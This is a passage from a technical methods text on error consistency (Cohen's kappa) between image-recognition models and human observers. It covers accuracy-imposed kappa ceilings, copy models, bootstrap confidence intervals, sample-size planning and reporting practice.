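It is therefore worth publishing kappa for every condition and both observers' accuracies alongside the average. The four counts from the two-by-two table are even more useful, because other researchers can recompute all of these values from them.

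### Pseudocode and public code

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
function kappa(a, b):
    # a and b: lists of 1 (right) and 0 (wrong), same image order
    p1 = mean(a)
    p2 = mean(b)
    observed = share of positions where a and b are equal
    expected = p1*p2 + (1 - p1)*(1 - p2)
    if expected == 1:
        return undefined
    return (observed - expected) / (1 - expected)

for each image set:
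    for each person tested on that set:
        for each scored condition:
            k = kappa(model's answers, person's answers)
        person_score = mean of k over conditions
    set_score = mean of person_score over people
final_score = mean of set_score over image sets
```

Two quick tests catch most mistakes in an implementation. The table with 620, 180, 80 and 120 images should give a kappa of 0.316, and an observer compared with itself should give exactly 1, as long as it gets at least one image right and one wrong.

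Two public Python packages do different parts of the work. The first, *modelvshuman*, calculates three measures of how closely a model matches people on the benchmark's images: accuracy difference, observed agreement and error consistency. The accuracy difference is the squared gap between the model's and a person's accuracy, averaged in the same way as kappa. The package also plots the results for each image set, which shows differences that the averages hide.

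Observed agreement and error consistency can rank models very differently. In the 2021 results from Geirhos and colleagues, Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, had the highest observed agreement with people of all 52 models, at 0.764, but its error consistency was only 0.169. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, had a lower observed agreement of 0.665 but a higher error consistency of 0.208. Noisy Student's much higher accuracy raised its observed agreement.

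The overall ranking in *modelvshuman* averages a model's ranks on all three measures, so a model can place above another that has higher error consistency. A version of the very large network ViT-22B is first in the package's published list with an error consistency of 0.258, while CLIP is second with 0.281. For studying shared errors, the error consistency column is more useful than the overall rank.

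The second package, by Klein and colleagues, analyses lists of right and wrong answers that researchers already have and helps them plan new experiments. It calculates confidence intervals and p-values for kappa and can correct a small bias that comes from estimating kappa on a limited number of images. It is the better choice for anyone with their own images and participants, while *modelvshuman* is more convenient for testing a new model against the existing human answers.

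## How a difference in accuracy limits kappa

Two observers can reach a kappa of 1 only if they are equally accurate. In the worked example with 1,000 images, the first observer is right on 800 and the second on 700. They agree most if the first observer also gets right all 700 images that the second gets right. The first is then right alone on another 100, so the two agree on at most 900 images. They agree least if the first observer's 200 errors and the second's 300 fall on different images, which leaves only 500 images on which they agree.

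The same reasoning works for any two accuracies p1 and p2. Geirhos and colleagues show that observed agreement is always between |p1 + p2 − 1| and 1 − |p1 − p2|. The upper limit exists because the more accurate observer must be right alone on at least a fraction |p1 − p2| of the images. The lower limit exists because the observers must both be right on some images if their accuracies add up to more than 1, and both be wrong on some if they add up to less.

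Putting these limits into the formula for kappa gives the highest and lowest values the pair can reach. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, expected agreement is 0.62, so the highest possible kappa is (0.90 − 0.62)/0.38 = 0.737 and the lowest is (0.50 − 0.62)/0.38 = −0.316.

The ceiling also has a shorter form, which uses the odds that each observer is right (its accuracy divided by its error rate):

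```
kappa ceiling = 2 / (1 + R)

R = odds of the more accurate observer / odds of the less accurate one
```

The odds of a correct response are 4 at 80% accuracy and 2.33 at 70%, so their ratio R is 1.71 and the ceiling on kappa is 2/2.71, or 0.737 again. The ceiling falls to 0.5 when one observer's odds are three times as high as the other's, and to 0.1 when they are nineteen times as high.

Because the ceiling depends on odds, the same gap in percentage points matters much more near the top of the scale:

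| Accuracies | Lowest possible kappa | Kappa ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | −0.98 | 0.80 |
| 80% and 70% | −0.32 | 0.74 |
| 95% and 85% | −0.08 | 0.46 |
| 99% and 89% | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, show that if two accuracies differ by d, kappa is at most (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), which is 0.80 for a gap of ten percentage points. Kappa can reach this limit only when the two accuracies lie equally far above and below 50%. People usually score well above 50%, so in most comparisons with them the highest possible kappa is lower.

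If two observers are equally accurate, kappa can reach 1, but it can reach −1 only if both are right exactly half the time. Negative values are therefore hard to interpret at high accuracy, where −0.08 may be the lowest kappa possible for the pair.

### Observers who are nearly always right or nearly always wrong

Kappa between a perfect observer and a less accurate one is always 0, and its possible range is already very narrow when one observer's accuracy is near 100%. A person who is right on 98% of images and a network that is right on 70% can have a kappa of at most 0.09. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect, because accuracy scores bunch up at the top of the scale and leave little room for differences.

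The corresponding floor effect occurs when a network can barely do the task. If a network does no better than guessing among the 16 categories, its kappa with a person who is right 75% of the time can be at most 0.04. Kappa would be that low even if the person correctly classified every image that the network got right.

A gap in accuracy limits how often two observers can agree, but it can also reduce the agreement expected by chance, which raises kappa for the same observed agreement. Two observers who are each right on half the images and agree on 60% have a kappa of 0.20. If their accuracies are 70% and 30% and they still agree on 60%, kappa is 0.31, the highest value possible with those accuracies. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the general result that, for the same observed agreement, kappa is lower when raters use the categories at similar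 rates.

### Ceilings in the 2020 experiment

Geirhos and colleagues published the accuracy of every participant and network in their 2020 experiment, but not the kappa ceilings that follow from them. The ceilings below are new calculations from the mean accuracies, for the standard network ResNet-50 and the ten participants:

| Images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Mean human accuracy | Kappa ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
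| Cue conflict | 18% | 77.5% | 0.12 |
| Edge drawings | 14% | 87.2% | 0.05 |
| Silhouettes | 54% | 75.4% | 0.55 |

On the cue-conflict images, Geirhos and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. This is more than half of the maximum that the two accuracies allow, though it looks negligible on a scale that ends at 1. It corresponds to people being right on about 90% of the images that ResNet-50 got right and about 75% of those it got wrong.

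The ceiling on kappa depends on each participant's accuracy. On these images, it is 0.07 for the most accurate participant and 0.24 for the least accurate, and it averages about 0.12 across all ten.

Kappa between two people on the same images averaged 0.331. Kappa between ResNet-50 and people could not have come near this value, even if people had recognised every image that ResNet-50 got right. The ceilings for pairs of people are much higher, about 0.77 on average, because people's accuracies are fairly similar. Networks also have similar accuracies to one another, so only kappa between people and networks has a very low ceiling. Some of the contrast between consistency within the groups and consistency between them therefore follows from accuracy alone, regardless of which images each observer got wrong.

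The limit is clearest on the edge drawings, where the highest possible kappa between ResNet-50 and people was about 0.05, so a value near 0 is almost uninformative. Even for DenseNet-201, the most accurate network on these drawings at 38%, the highest possible kappa was only 0.17. A low kappa on silhouettes would be much better evidence that the errors are unrelated.

Klein and colleagues found the same problem in the 2021 benchmark, where the accuracies of models and people are so far apart in many conditions that the ceiling on kappa is very low. Researchers still tend to judge kappa against a maximum of 1. Li and colleagues, for example, note that 1 is theoretically possible and conclude from values between 0.15 and 0.45 that people and machines still behave quite differently. That may be true, but a kappa of 0.45 is close to the maximum for a pair with a ceiling of 0.5.

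### Is kappa independent of accuracy?

In the main text of their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues describe kappa as a score "disentangled from accuracy". In the appendix, however, they write that it "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it".

Their evidence for the first claim is a simulation of independent observers with many different accuracies. The correlation between kappa and expected agreement was practically zero (−0.00015). This shows that high accuracy alone doesn't push kappa above 0, which is an advantage over counting agreements. But the simulated observers had no tendency to share errors, so the simulation can't show whether two pairs that share errors to the same degree will get the same kappa at different accuracies. The ceilings on kappa show that they often can't.

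The paper plots the limits on kappa against expected agreement, which hides some of them. Different pairs of accuracies can give the same expected agreement. When expected agreement is at least 0.5, one of those pairs has equal accuracies, so the plotted upper limit is 1. For example, ResNet-50 and people have an expected agreement of 0.52 on silhouettes, so their plotted limit would be 1, although their actual accuracies allow a kappa of at most 0.55. The plotted limit is much closer to the limit set by the actual accuracies when one observer is right on more than half the images and the other on fewer than half. For the cue-conflict images, the plotted limit is 0.12.

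One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Geirhos and colleagues asked whether kappa separates accuracy from strategy. The reviewer said that both the size and the variability of kappa seemed to depend on expected agreement, and doubted that kappa values at different levels of expected agreement could be compared. The reviewer also noted that human-human and human-network consistency differed strikingly only on edge drawings and cue-conflict images, where the accuracy gap was largest. On silhouettes, both the gap and the difference in kappa were smaller.

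The reviewer suggested dividing kappa by the width of its confidence interval at the given expected agreement. This would measure how surprising a value would be if the observers were independent, but not how many errors they share, and the score would grow with the number of images. The reviewer's better suggestion was to repeat the comparison on images where people and networks are about equally accurate. The reviewer was satisfied with the authors' reply. The low kappa on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where accuracy is about equal, does answer the objection, although it is based on very few errors.

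Qian and colleagues later reanalysed the answers to the edge drawings and found that kappa was low for pairs with a large accuracy gap. They concluded that the gap explains at least part of the low consistency between people and networks. They suggest that it may also explain why networks trained on very large datasets seem more human-like. These networks are more accurate on unfamiliar images, which brings them closer to human accuracy and raises the highest kappa they can reach with people.

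Part of the gap in accuracy may come from how the experimenters converted 1,000 class probabilities into 16 answers. When Qian and colleagues instead trained a new classifier on the networks' internal features, the networks became more accurate on the edge drawings. Changing the conversion step can therefore raise the maximum possible kappa without changing how the network processes the image.

Some researchers still hold that accuracy does not limit kappa. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes and compared their errors with those of ten people. They point out that kappa is a rescaled covariance, so it measures whether a model tends to be right on images that people also find easy. They argue that accuracy fixes only the average number of right answers, so accuracy and kappa are "free to vary independently".

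A difference in accuracy limits kappa because answers are either right or wrong, though many other kinds of measurement have no such limit. A model that makes errors on 5% of images can share errors with a person on at most 5% of images, which limits the covariance between their errors. The people in this study were 71.9% accurate on average, so kappa between a person with that accuracy and a model with 95% accuracy could be at most 0.24.

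Here 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, the reverse of the gap in 2020. Athreya and Malladi found that 30 of these 34 had a lower kappa with people than the 0.489 that people had with one another. They interpret this as evidence that accuracy and human-likeness are separate properties. But no model above about 89% accuracy could have reached 0.489, whatever errors it made, so the lower kappa of such models is partly a result of their high accuracy.

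### The copy model

The copy model of Klein and colleagues makes the effect of accuracy more concrete. Their first proposition is the rule for equally accurate observers, whose kappa equals the share of copied answers, or copy probability. Their second covers unequal accuracies and adds a mismatch factor f. For right-or-wrong answers it becomes:

```
kappa = c × f

f = 2 p1 (1 − p1) / [p1 (1 − p2) + p2 (1 − p1)]

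c   copy probability
p1  accuracy of the observer being copied (the reference)
p2  overall accuracy of the observer that copies
```

Suppose a person is right on 90% of images, and a model that is right on 60% overall copies half of its answers from that person. The copied half is 90% accurate, so the other half must be 30% accurate to give 60% overall. The two always agree on the copied half, and they agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the other half. Observed agreement is 0.67, expected agreement is 0.58, and kappa is 0.09/0.42 = 0.21. The formula gives the same result, with f = 0.18/0.42 = 0.43.

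Anyone who read this kappa as a copy probability would conclude that the model copies 21% of its answers, when it actually copies 50%. The error depends heavily on how accurate the person is. In the next table, the model's accuracy is always 60% and it always copies half of its answers:

| Person's accuracy | Factor f | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0.21 |
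| 98% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that kappa can't reveal copying when one observer is perfect. The model takes half of its answers from the person, but the person makes no errors for it to copy.

The last line of the proof in the appendix by Klein and colleagues has a misprint. The numerator there is the same as the denominator, which would make f equal to 1 for every pair. The formula in the main text is correct.

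The first row shows the advantage of a reference observer with 50% accuracy. Such an observer agrees with any independent observer on half the images, because it is equally likely to be right or wrong whatever the other does. For every model, expected agreement is therefore 0.5, f is 1, and kappa equals the copy probability. Klein and colleagues recommend a 50% target for this reason. At their other target, 75%, the distortion of kappa is still fairly small in this example.

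Using a person with 50% accuracy as the reference removes the factor, but kappa still has a ceiling. A model with 90% accuracy can copy at most 20% of its answers from that person, because half of the copied answers are wrong and the model makes errors on only 10% of images, so its kappa can't exceed 0.20. A model with 60% accuracy could copy up to 80%. Klein and colleagues hope that their recommendation will keep highly accurate models from looking less human merely because they make fewer errors. It makes these models' kappas easier to interpret, but a very accurate model will still have a low kappa.

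The copy probability also depends on which observer copies from the other. A kappa of 0.21 between the 90% accurate person and the 60% accurate model fits equally well with the model copying 50% of its answers from the person or the person copying about 19% from the model. Researchers who report a copy probability should therefore say which observer they treated as the reference.

### Dividing kappa by its ceiling

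One way to adjust for the limit that accuracy places on kappa is to divide kappa by its maximum. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (Safak, 2020) proposes a score of this kind. It is 0 when observed agreement equals expected agreement, 1 when agreement is as high as the two raters' rates allow, and −1 when it is as low as they allow. For the observers with accuracies of 80% and 70%, the score is 0.316/0.737 = 0.43. They would both be right on 560 images by chance and on 700 at most. They are both right on 620, which is 43% of the way from 560 to 700.

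Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the same idea to language models that judge whether claims are true. They divide the correlation between two models' errors by the highest correlation that the error rates allow. For right-or-wrong answers, the result equals Safak's score, because the accuracies fix the denominators of both kappa and the correlation, so each denominator cancels when the measure is divided by its maximum.

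In the copy model, the score is also the amount copied as a fraction of the most that could be copied. The 60% model can copy at most two-thirds of its answers from the 90% person, because copying more would raise its accuracy above 60%. If it copies half of its answers, that is three-quarters of the maximum, and kappa divided by its ceiling is exactly 0.75.

One drawback of rescaling is that it removes a difference that researchers may care about. In one of Safak's examples, two raters agree on only 20% of the cases but get the top rescaled score of 1. The equivalent in image recognition is a pair of observers who are 10% and 90% accurate, where the second is right on every image that the first gets right. Their kappa before rescaling is 0.02. Safak argues that the rescaled score captures the raters' "intent-to-agree" and that their different rates prevent them from agreeing more. Cohen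 had already rejected this argument in 1960, in a passage that Safak quotes, on the grounds that disagreement forced by the raters' rates is still disagreement and has the same bad consequences as any other.

Whether kappa or the rescaled score is better depends on the question. A network that fails to recognise 90% of the objects does not behave like a person who recognises nearly all of them, so a rescaled score of 1 would be a strange description of the pair. But if the question is only whether the network's few successes are on images that people find easy, the rescaled score is the better measure.

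Rescaling also magnifies noise when the ceiling is low. ResNet-50 was right on about 22 of the 160 edge drawings. A typical participant would be right on about 19 of those 22 by chance, and on all 22 at most. The rescaled score's range from 0 to 1 therefore covers about three images, so changing one answer can move it by a third, while kappa itself would change by less than 0.02.

Dividing kappa by its ceiling can be misleading. On the cue-conflict images, this gives about 0.57 for ResNet-50 paired with people and about 0.43 for pairs of people. Taken at face value, these ratios would mean that ResNet-50 is more consistent with people than people are with one another.

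An odds ratio is a useful check here because, unlike kappa, it has no ceiling that depends on the accuracies. It divides the odds that a person is right on images the other observer gets right by the odds that the person is right on images the other observer gets wrong. Calculated from the average accuracies and kappas, the ratio is about 3 when the other observer is ResNet-50 and about 5 when it is another person. People still predict each other's errors better than ResNet-50 does, but the difference looks much smaller than the one between the kappas of 0.068 and 0.331.

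Safak also warns that researchers can use the score to compare pairs of raters only if the pairs have the same expected agreement and the same limits. This rules out most comparisons for which researchers would want a correction. The suggested workaround is to calculate how often the raters would agree if they had the same score but used all categories equally often. With two categories and a positive score, this rate is the average of the score and 1, so the conversion adds no information about the raters.

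It is safer to leave kappa unchanged and report its ceiling next to it. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting the maximum kappa this way to warn readers that kappa may not represent the data well. For ResNet-50 on cue-conflict images, readers can see from "0.068, with a ceiling of 0.12" that the value is low and could not have been much higher.

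The word "ceiling" can cause confusion because many researchers use it for the consistency between people. Brain-Score, for example, divides a model's kappa in each condition by the kappa between people in that condition. The result shows how close the model comes to a typical person, but it doesn't correct for a difference between the model's accuracy and people's accuracy.

Klein and colleagues advise against leaving conditions with a low ceiling out of a benchmark. The ceiling depends on the model's accuracy as well as people's, so each model would have its own set of conditions and the models' average scores would no longer be comparable. A study of a single model doesn't have this problem, but the researchers should set the cut-off before they calculate kappa, so that they can't choose the conditions that give the result they hoped for.

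## How many images are needed and how to report uncertainty

Every kappa is calculated from a limited set of images, and another set of equally hard images would have given a somewhat different value. This variation must be taken into account when judging whether two observers share more errors than independent observers would by chance, or whether two kappas differ, for example whether one model really resembles people more than another does. Detecting a difference between two kappas usually takes many more images than detecting that one kappa differs from 0. Klein and colleagues point out that several studies have nevertheless published kappas with no measure of uncertainty.

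### Is kappa above chance?

Two observers with unrelated errors have a kappa of 0 on average, but in any one experiment their errors will coincide slightly more or less often than expected. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues simulated such observers to find out how much kappa varies by chance. They took pairs of accuracies from a grid of 4,200 by 4,200 values. For each pair, they generated random right and wrong answers five times and computed kappa each time, which gave 88.2 million kappas. They then grouped the kappas by expected agreement, in steps of one percentage point, and found the range that contained 95% of the kappas in each group. A measured kappa outside the range for its expected agreement is unlikely to come from independent observers.

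With 160 images, kappa for two equally accurate observers can fall anywhere from roughly −0.15 to 0.15 by chance. With 1,280 images, that range narrows to about −0.05 to 0.05. A kappa of 0.10 between two such observers could therefore easily be due to chance on the smaller set but not on the larger one.

The range is narrower when the accuracies differ. On the 1,280 cue-conflict images, ResNet-50 had an average kappa of 0.068 with people, but independent observers with the same accuracies would rarely get above 0.03, so the network and the people share some errors beyond chance, though not many. On the 160 edge drawings, ResNet-50 was right so rarely that an independent network with the same accuracy would reach the highest possible kappa with a typical participant about 4% of the time. Even that kappa would therefore have been weak evidence of agreement beyond chance.

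Geirhos and colleagues used a simulation partly because the formula that Cohen published for kappa's uncertainty in 1960 was wrong. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt corrected it in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (1969). They explain that the old formula made two contradictory assumptions, that each rater uses each category a fixed number of times and that the counts inside the table vary freely.

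The old formula usually overestimates the uncertainty. In an example with 200 cases and a kappa of 0.429, it gives a variance of 0.003810 instead of the correct 0.002885, and a 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.55 instead of 0.32 to 0.53. This error is more likely to make researchers miss a real effect than report a false one. Geirhos and colleagues found that many publications still used the old interval.

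Their own simulation has a weakness too. It groups pairs by expected agreement, so pairs with quite different accuracies share one range. Klein and colleagues avoid this by simulating the particular pair under study:

1. Draw a plausible true accuracy for each observer from a beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1.
2. Generate as many answers as there were images for each observer, independently and at those accuracies.
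3. Compute kappa from the simulated answers.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated kappas that are at least as far from 0 as the real one.

The first step is needed because a limited number of images gives only an estimate of an observer's accuracy. Someone who is right on 120 of 160 images probably has a true accuracy between 68% and 81%.

The paper's formula for the beta distribution has a small error. If all accuracies are equally plausible beforehand, the two parameters should be the number of right answers plus one and the number of wrong answers plus one, but the paper omits the "plus one" from both. This hardly matters in most cases, but if an observer made no errors, the printed formula doesn't define a distribution.

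Klein and colleagues ran the test on a version of CLIP and the human participants in model-vs-human. Kappa differed significantly from 0 in most conditions, and the exceptions had values close to 0. Many such tests are likely to produce some false alarms. Even if a model's errors were unrelated to people's, about ten of the benchmark's 206 kappas would have p-values below 0.05.

### A confidence interval from resampling

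A p-value doesn't show how precisely an experiment has measured kappa. For this, Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard method that treats the tested images as a stand-in for all the images that researchers could have tested. With two observers and one condition, it works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row per image, containing both observers' scores for that image.
2. Draw as many rows as there are images, at random and with replacement. Some images will come up several times and others not at all.
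3. Compute kappa from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and sort the resulting kappas.
5. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

For the earlier example with 1,000 images and a kappa of 0.316, the interval is about 0.25 to 0.38. If the same percentages had come from 160 images, it would be about 0.16 to 0.48.

When images are resampled, the two observers' scores for each image have to stay together. Drawing images separately for each observer would be like shuffling one of the lists, and kappa would be close to 0 in every resample. When several people have classified the same images, each row should contain everyone's scores, because an image that the model gets wrong affects the model's kappa with every person.

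For a benchmark score, the resampling has to cover the whole calculation:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    for each image set and each scored condition:
        draw images with replacement, keeping all scores for an image together
        compute kappa between the model and each person
    average the kappas exactly as in the real analysis
    store the final score
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the stored scores
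```

Computing an interval for each condition and averaging the end points would make the final score's interval too wide. Chance deviations in different conditions partly cancel out, so the final score is much more precise than a typical kappa for a single condition.

Computing kappa is so fast that there is little reason to use fewer than 10,000 resamples. Klein and colleagues used 10,000 for their benchmark analysis. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of language models, also used 10,000 for some results, because with 2,000 the intervals changed noticeably with the random seed.

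### Where the bootstrap goes wrong

Kappa estimates tend to be too low when there are few images and an observer is almost always right. Suppose a person makes three errors on 160 images. About 5% of resamples will contain none of the three. The person then looks perfect, so kappa is 0 if the other observer made any errors and undefined if not. If the original kappa was positive, these zeros pull the resampled values down. The same thing can happen in the experiment itself, since a small set of easy images may include none that the person would get wrong. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the estimates fell below the true kappa for this reason, and they were also too low for observers who were almost always wrong.

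A simple check is to compare the mean of the resampled kappas with the original kappa. Vanbelle and Albert, in *A bootstrap method for comparing correlated kappa coefficients*, cite the rule that the difference is negligible if it is at most a quarter of the standard error (the standard deviation of the resampled kappas).

The bootstrap can also give an interval with no width. If one observer made no errors and the other made some, kappa is 0 in every resample where it is defined, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. This happens because the images were too easy, and it doesn't mean that kappa is known with certainty. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the same problem with failure rates. One model had no failures in 40 scenarios, so resampling gave a failure rate of 0, but an exact formula showed that the true rate could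 be as high as 8.8%.

Resampling images measures only the uncertainty from the choice of images. It doesn't show how much kappa would change if the researchers retrained the network from a different random start, corrected wrong labels, or tested the same person on another day.

### Uncertainty that comes from the people

A confidence interval computed by resampling only the images applies only to the people who took part. To generalize to other people, researchers have to resample the participants as well. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), which compares image and video generators with human judgements, draws participants and scenes independently in each of 10,000 rounds. It resamples scenes rather than individual images, which is sensible whenever several test images come from one original.

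*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses intervals that account for variation across both people and images. Agreement between four models and people was close to the 50% expected by chance, even on images that all participants had classified the same way, and every interval included 50%. The width of the intervals matters a lot for results like this, because a wide interval that includes chance is also compatible with agreement well above chance.

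Resampling people works poorly for most model-vs-human sets because they have only four participants. Four people give only 35 different combinations, none of which includes anyone unlike those four. A resample will also often contain the same person twice, and that person has a kappa of 1 with their own copy. When measuring consistency between people, such pairs have to be left out, or people will look far more consistent with one another than they are.

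Kappas that share an observer are not independent either. Ten people form 45 pairs, but each person belongs to nine of them, so one unusual participant shifts nine kappas. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for group averages from the spread of the individual kappas. Such an interval is too narrow if it treats all 45 kappas as independent. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether more accurate networks were more consistent with people by fitting a line through 160 kappas from only 16 networks and ten people. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* handles a similar problem by also resampling whole families of related models.

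### Do two kappas differ?

Researchers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. A difference is usually real if the intervals don't overlap, but it may be real even if they do, because both models classified the same images and were compared with the same people. A resample with many images on which people made unusual errors will probably lower both kappas, and the difference between them will change much less.

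For example, suppose two models have kappas of 0.20 and 0.30 with people, each with a standard error of 0.05. Their intervals are about 0.10 to 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.40, which overlap a lot. But if the two kappas have a correlation of 0.8 across resamples, the interval for the difference is about 0.04 to 0.16, so the second model is very probably more consistent with people.

The better method is to compute both kappas from the same resampled images each time, subtract one from the other, and take the central 95% of the differences. If this interval excludes 0, the kappas differ significantly. Vanbelle and Albert trace the method to a 1996 paper by McKenzie and colleagues, who compared two questionnaires for depression with medical diagnoses of 50 patients. One questionnaire had a kappa of 0.54 with the diagnoses and the other had 0.75, but the interval for the difference included 0.

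Vanbelle and Albert extended the method to more than two kappas and tested it on simulated data in which three kappas were truly equal. With 50 to 100 cases, the method wrongly found a difference in 5.6% to 8.9% of the simulations, rather than the intended 5%. A barely significant result from a small experiment therefore deserves some suspicion.

If the two kappas come from different sets of images, there is no pairing to preserve, so researchers can resample each condition separately and then subtract one kappa from the other.

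### How many images are enough

Klein and colleagues use their copy model to plan experiments. The researcher chooses two accuracies, a true kappa and a number of images, then simulates the experiment many times to see how much the measured kappa varies. Even with 400 images, the central 95% of measured kappas spanned a range of about 0.2, which is roughly the difference between human-human and human-model consistency in the 2021 benchmark.

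Their procedure copies a fixed number of answers in each simulated experiment, but in a real experiment that number would vary with the images. It is better to decide separately for each image whether the second observer copies. At 75% accuracy and a kappa of 0.5, fixing the number makes the intervals about 13% too narrow.

A formula can replace the simulation when the number of images is fairly large. Cantor (1996), in *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa*, writes the standard error as the square root of Q/N, where N is the number of images and Q depends only on the two accuracies and the true kappa. The next table uses the 1969 variance formula to give the approximate width of a 95% interval when the true kappa is 0.5 and both observers are equally accurate:

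| Accuracy of both observers | 160 images | 400 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many images. Making the images harder can greatly reduce the number needed, since 400 images at 75% accuracy give a narrower interval than 1,000 images at 95%.

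The width of the confidence interval also depends on the true kappa, which is unknown in advance. Klein and colleagues found the widest intervals at a kappa of 0.5. Cantor's calculations put the widest intervals at a lower kappa that depends on accuracy. For two equally accurate observers, it is 0 at 50% accuracy, about 0.19 at 70%, and about 0.37 at 90%. Cantor also lists the largest possible Q for each pair of accuracies, which is the safe value to use for planning.

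As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, at a target accuracy of about 75%. At the pace of the 2018 laboratory experiments, 1,000 trials would take a person about 37 minutes, not counting breaks. Following the rule doesn't guarantee a precise kappa in every condition, though. Participants in the benchmark's blur experiment classified 1,280 images each, but only 160 at each level of blur. Drawing conclusions about a single level requires far more images at that level.

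Comparing models takes even more images. By Cantor's method, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between kappas of 0.20 and 0.30 requires about 1,700 images per kappa, if all observers are 70% accurate and each kappa comes from its own set of images. Detecting the difference between 0.20 and 0.25 would require about 6,700, or four hours of uninterrupted work per person. Using the same images for both models lowers these numbers, sometimes by a lot, but small differences still take many images to establish.

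### What happened to the published rankings

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to model-vs-human, resampling the data 10,000 times and recalculating the scores of all 52 models each time. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than models were with people, so the choice of images doesn't explain that gap. The difference in accuracy may explain part of it, because resampling doesn't remove the kappa ceiling.

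The order of the models was less certain. Each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The researchers measured how much the ranking changed with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average tau between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88. This means that a pair of models has a 94% chance of keeping its order, not 88% as Klein and colleagues interpret it, because tau is the share of pairs in the same order (94%) minus the share in the opposite order (6%).

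For 52 models, 6% is about 80 of the 1,326 pairs. Most of these pairs probably have similar scores. The benchmark can therefore separate models near the top from models near the bottom, but a difference of a few places in the ranking means little.

For Brain-Score, Klein and colleagues had to estimate the uncertainty indirectly because the benchmark doesn't store the models' answers to individual images. Brain-Score divides each model's kappa by the kappa between people, so they first reversed that division to recover the model's kappa. They then used the copy model to simulate answers that would produce that kappa. The simulation also required the model's accuracy, which they didn't know, so they used the middle of the mathematically possible range.

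A version of CLIP came first among the 30 models with the highest kappas, but the intervals were so wide that any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. These intervals are rougher than those for model-vs-human. They may also be too narrow, because the researchers simulated a separate set of model answers for each person. A real model gives one answer per image, so its kappas with different people are correlated.

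### Reporting checklist

A paper that uses error consistency should let readers judge both the size of each kappa and its precision. It should include:

- the number of images in each condition and the number of people who classified them
- both observers' accuracies and the kappa ceiling next to each kappa
- a 95% confidence interval for each kappa and for the final average, with the number of resamples
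- whether the resampling covered images, people or both
- how many resamples gave an undefined kappa, and what the researchers did with them
- for a claim that kappa is above chance, the p-value and the total number of tests
- for a claim that one model is more consistent with people than another, an interval for the difference, calculated on the same images
- for a ranking, how often pairs of models swap places across resamples
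- a public file of every observer's right and wrong answers, image by image, so that other researchers don't have to reconstruct them as Klein and colleagues did for Brain-Score

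## Comparing one model's errors on clean and distorted copies of the same images

Comparing a model's right-or-wrong answers on clean photographs with its answers on distorted copies is a different design from the one Geirhos and colleagues used, so kappa values from the two designs don't belong in the same ranking. Few studies appear to calculate kappa between clean and distorted copies.

In this design, it helps to rearrange the formula for kappa:

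```
kappa = 1 − changed / expected

changed   share of images that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right
expected  the same share if clean and distorted answers were unrelated
          = p_clean (1 − p_dist) + p_dist (1 − p_clean)
```

Kappa is therefore high when distortion changes far fewer answers than expected from the two accuracies. A small number of changed answers does not by itself guarantee a high kappa.

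### Why a robust model can have the lower kappa

Suppose a model correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 clean photographs but only 600 of the blurred copies, and that it also classifies the clean versions of those 600 correctly. This is the most consistent result its accuracies allow. The model is right on one copy and wrong on the other for 350 photographs, compared with an expected 410 if its correctness on the two sets were independent. Kappa is therefore 1 − 350/410, or 0.146.

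A much more robust model might be right on 950 of 1,000 clean photographs and 930 of their blurred copies. If it is right on 885 in both versions, 65 only when clean, 45 only when blurred and 5 in neither, blur changed whether it was right on 110 photographs. But with so few errors, 113 such changes would be expected by chance, so kappa is 0.03.

The next table calls these models "fragile" and "erratic", and adds a "steady" model with the same accuracies as the erratic one:

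| | Fragile | Erratic | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clean | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy, blurred | 60% | 93% | 93% |
| Right both times | 600 | 885 | 925 |
| Right only when clean (lost) | 350 | 65 | 25 |
| Right only when blurred (recovered) | 0 | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong both times | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Kappa | 0.146 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Kappa ceiling | 0.146 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Share of right answers lost | 37% | 7% | 3% |
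| Share of wrong answers recovered | 0% | 90% | 10% |

This kappa does not rank models by robustness. The erratic model is far more robust than the fragile one but has a lower kappa. The erratic and steady models have identical accuracies, so they are equally robust, but their kappas differ by 0.70.

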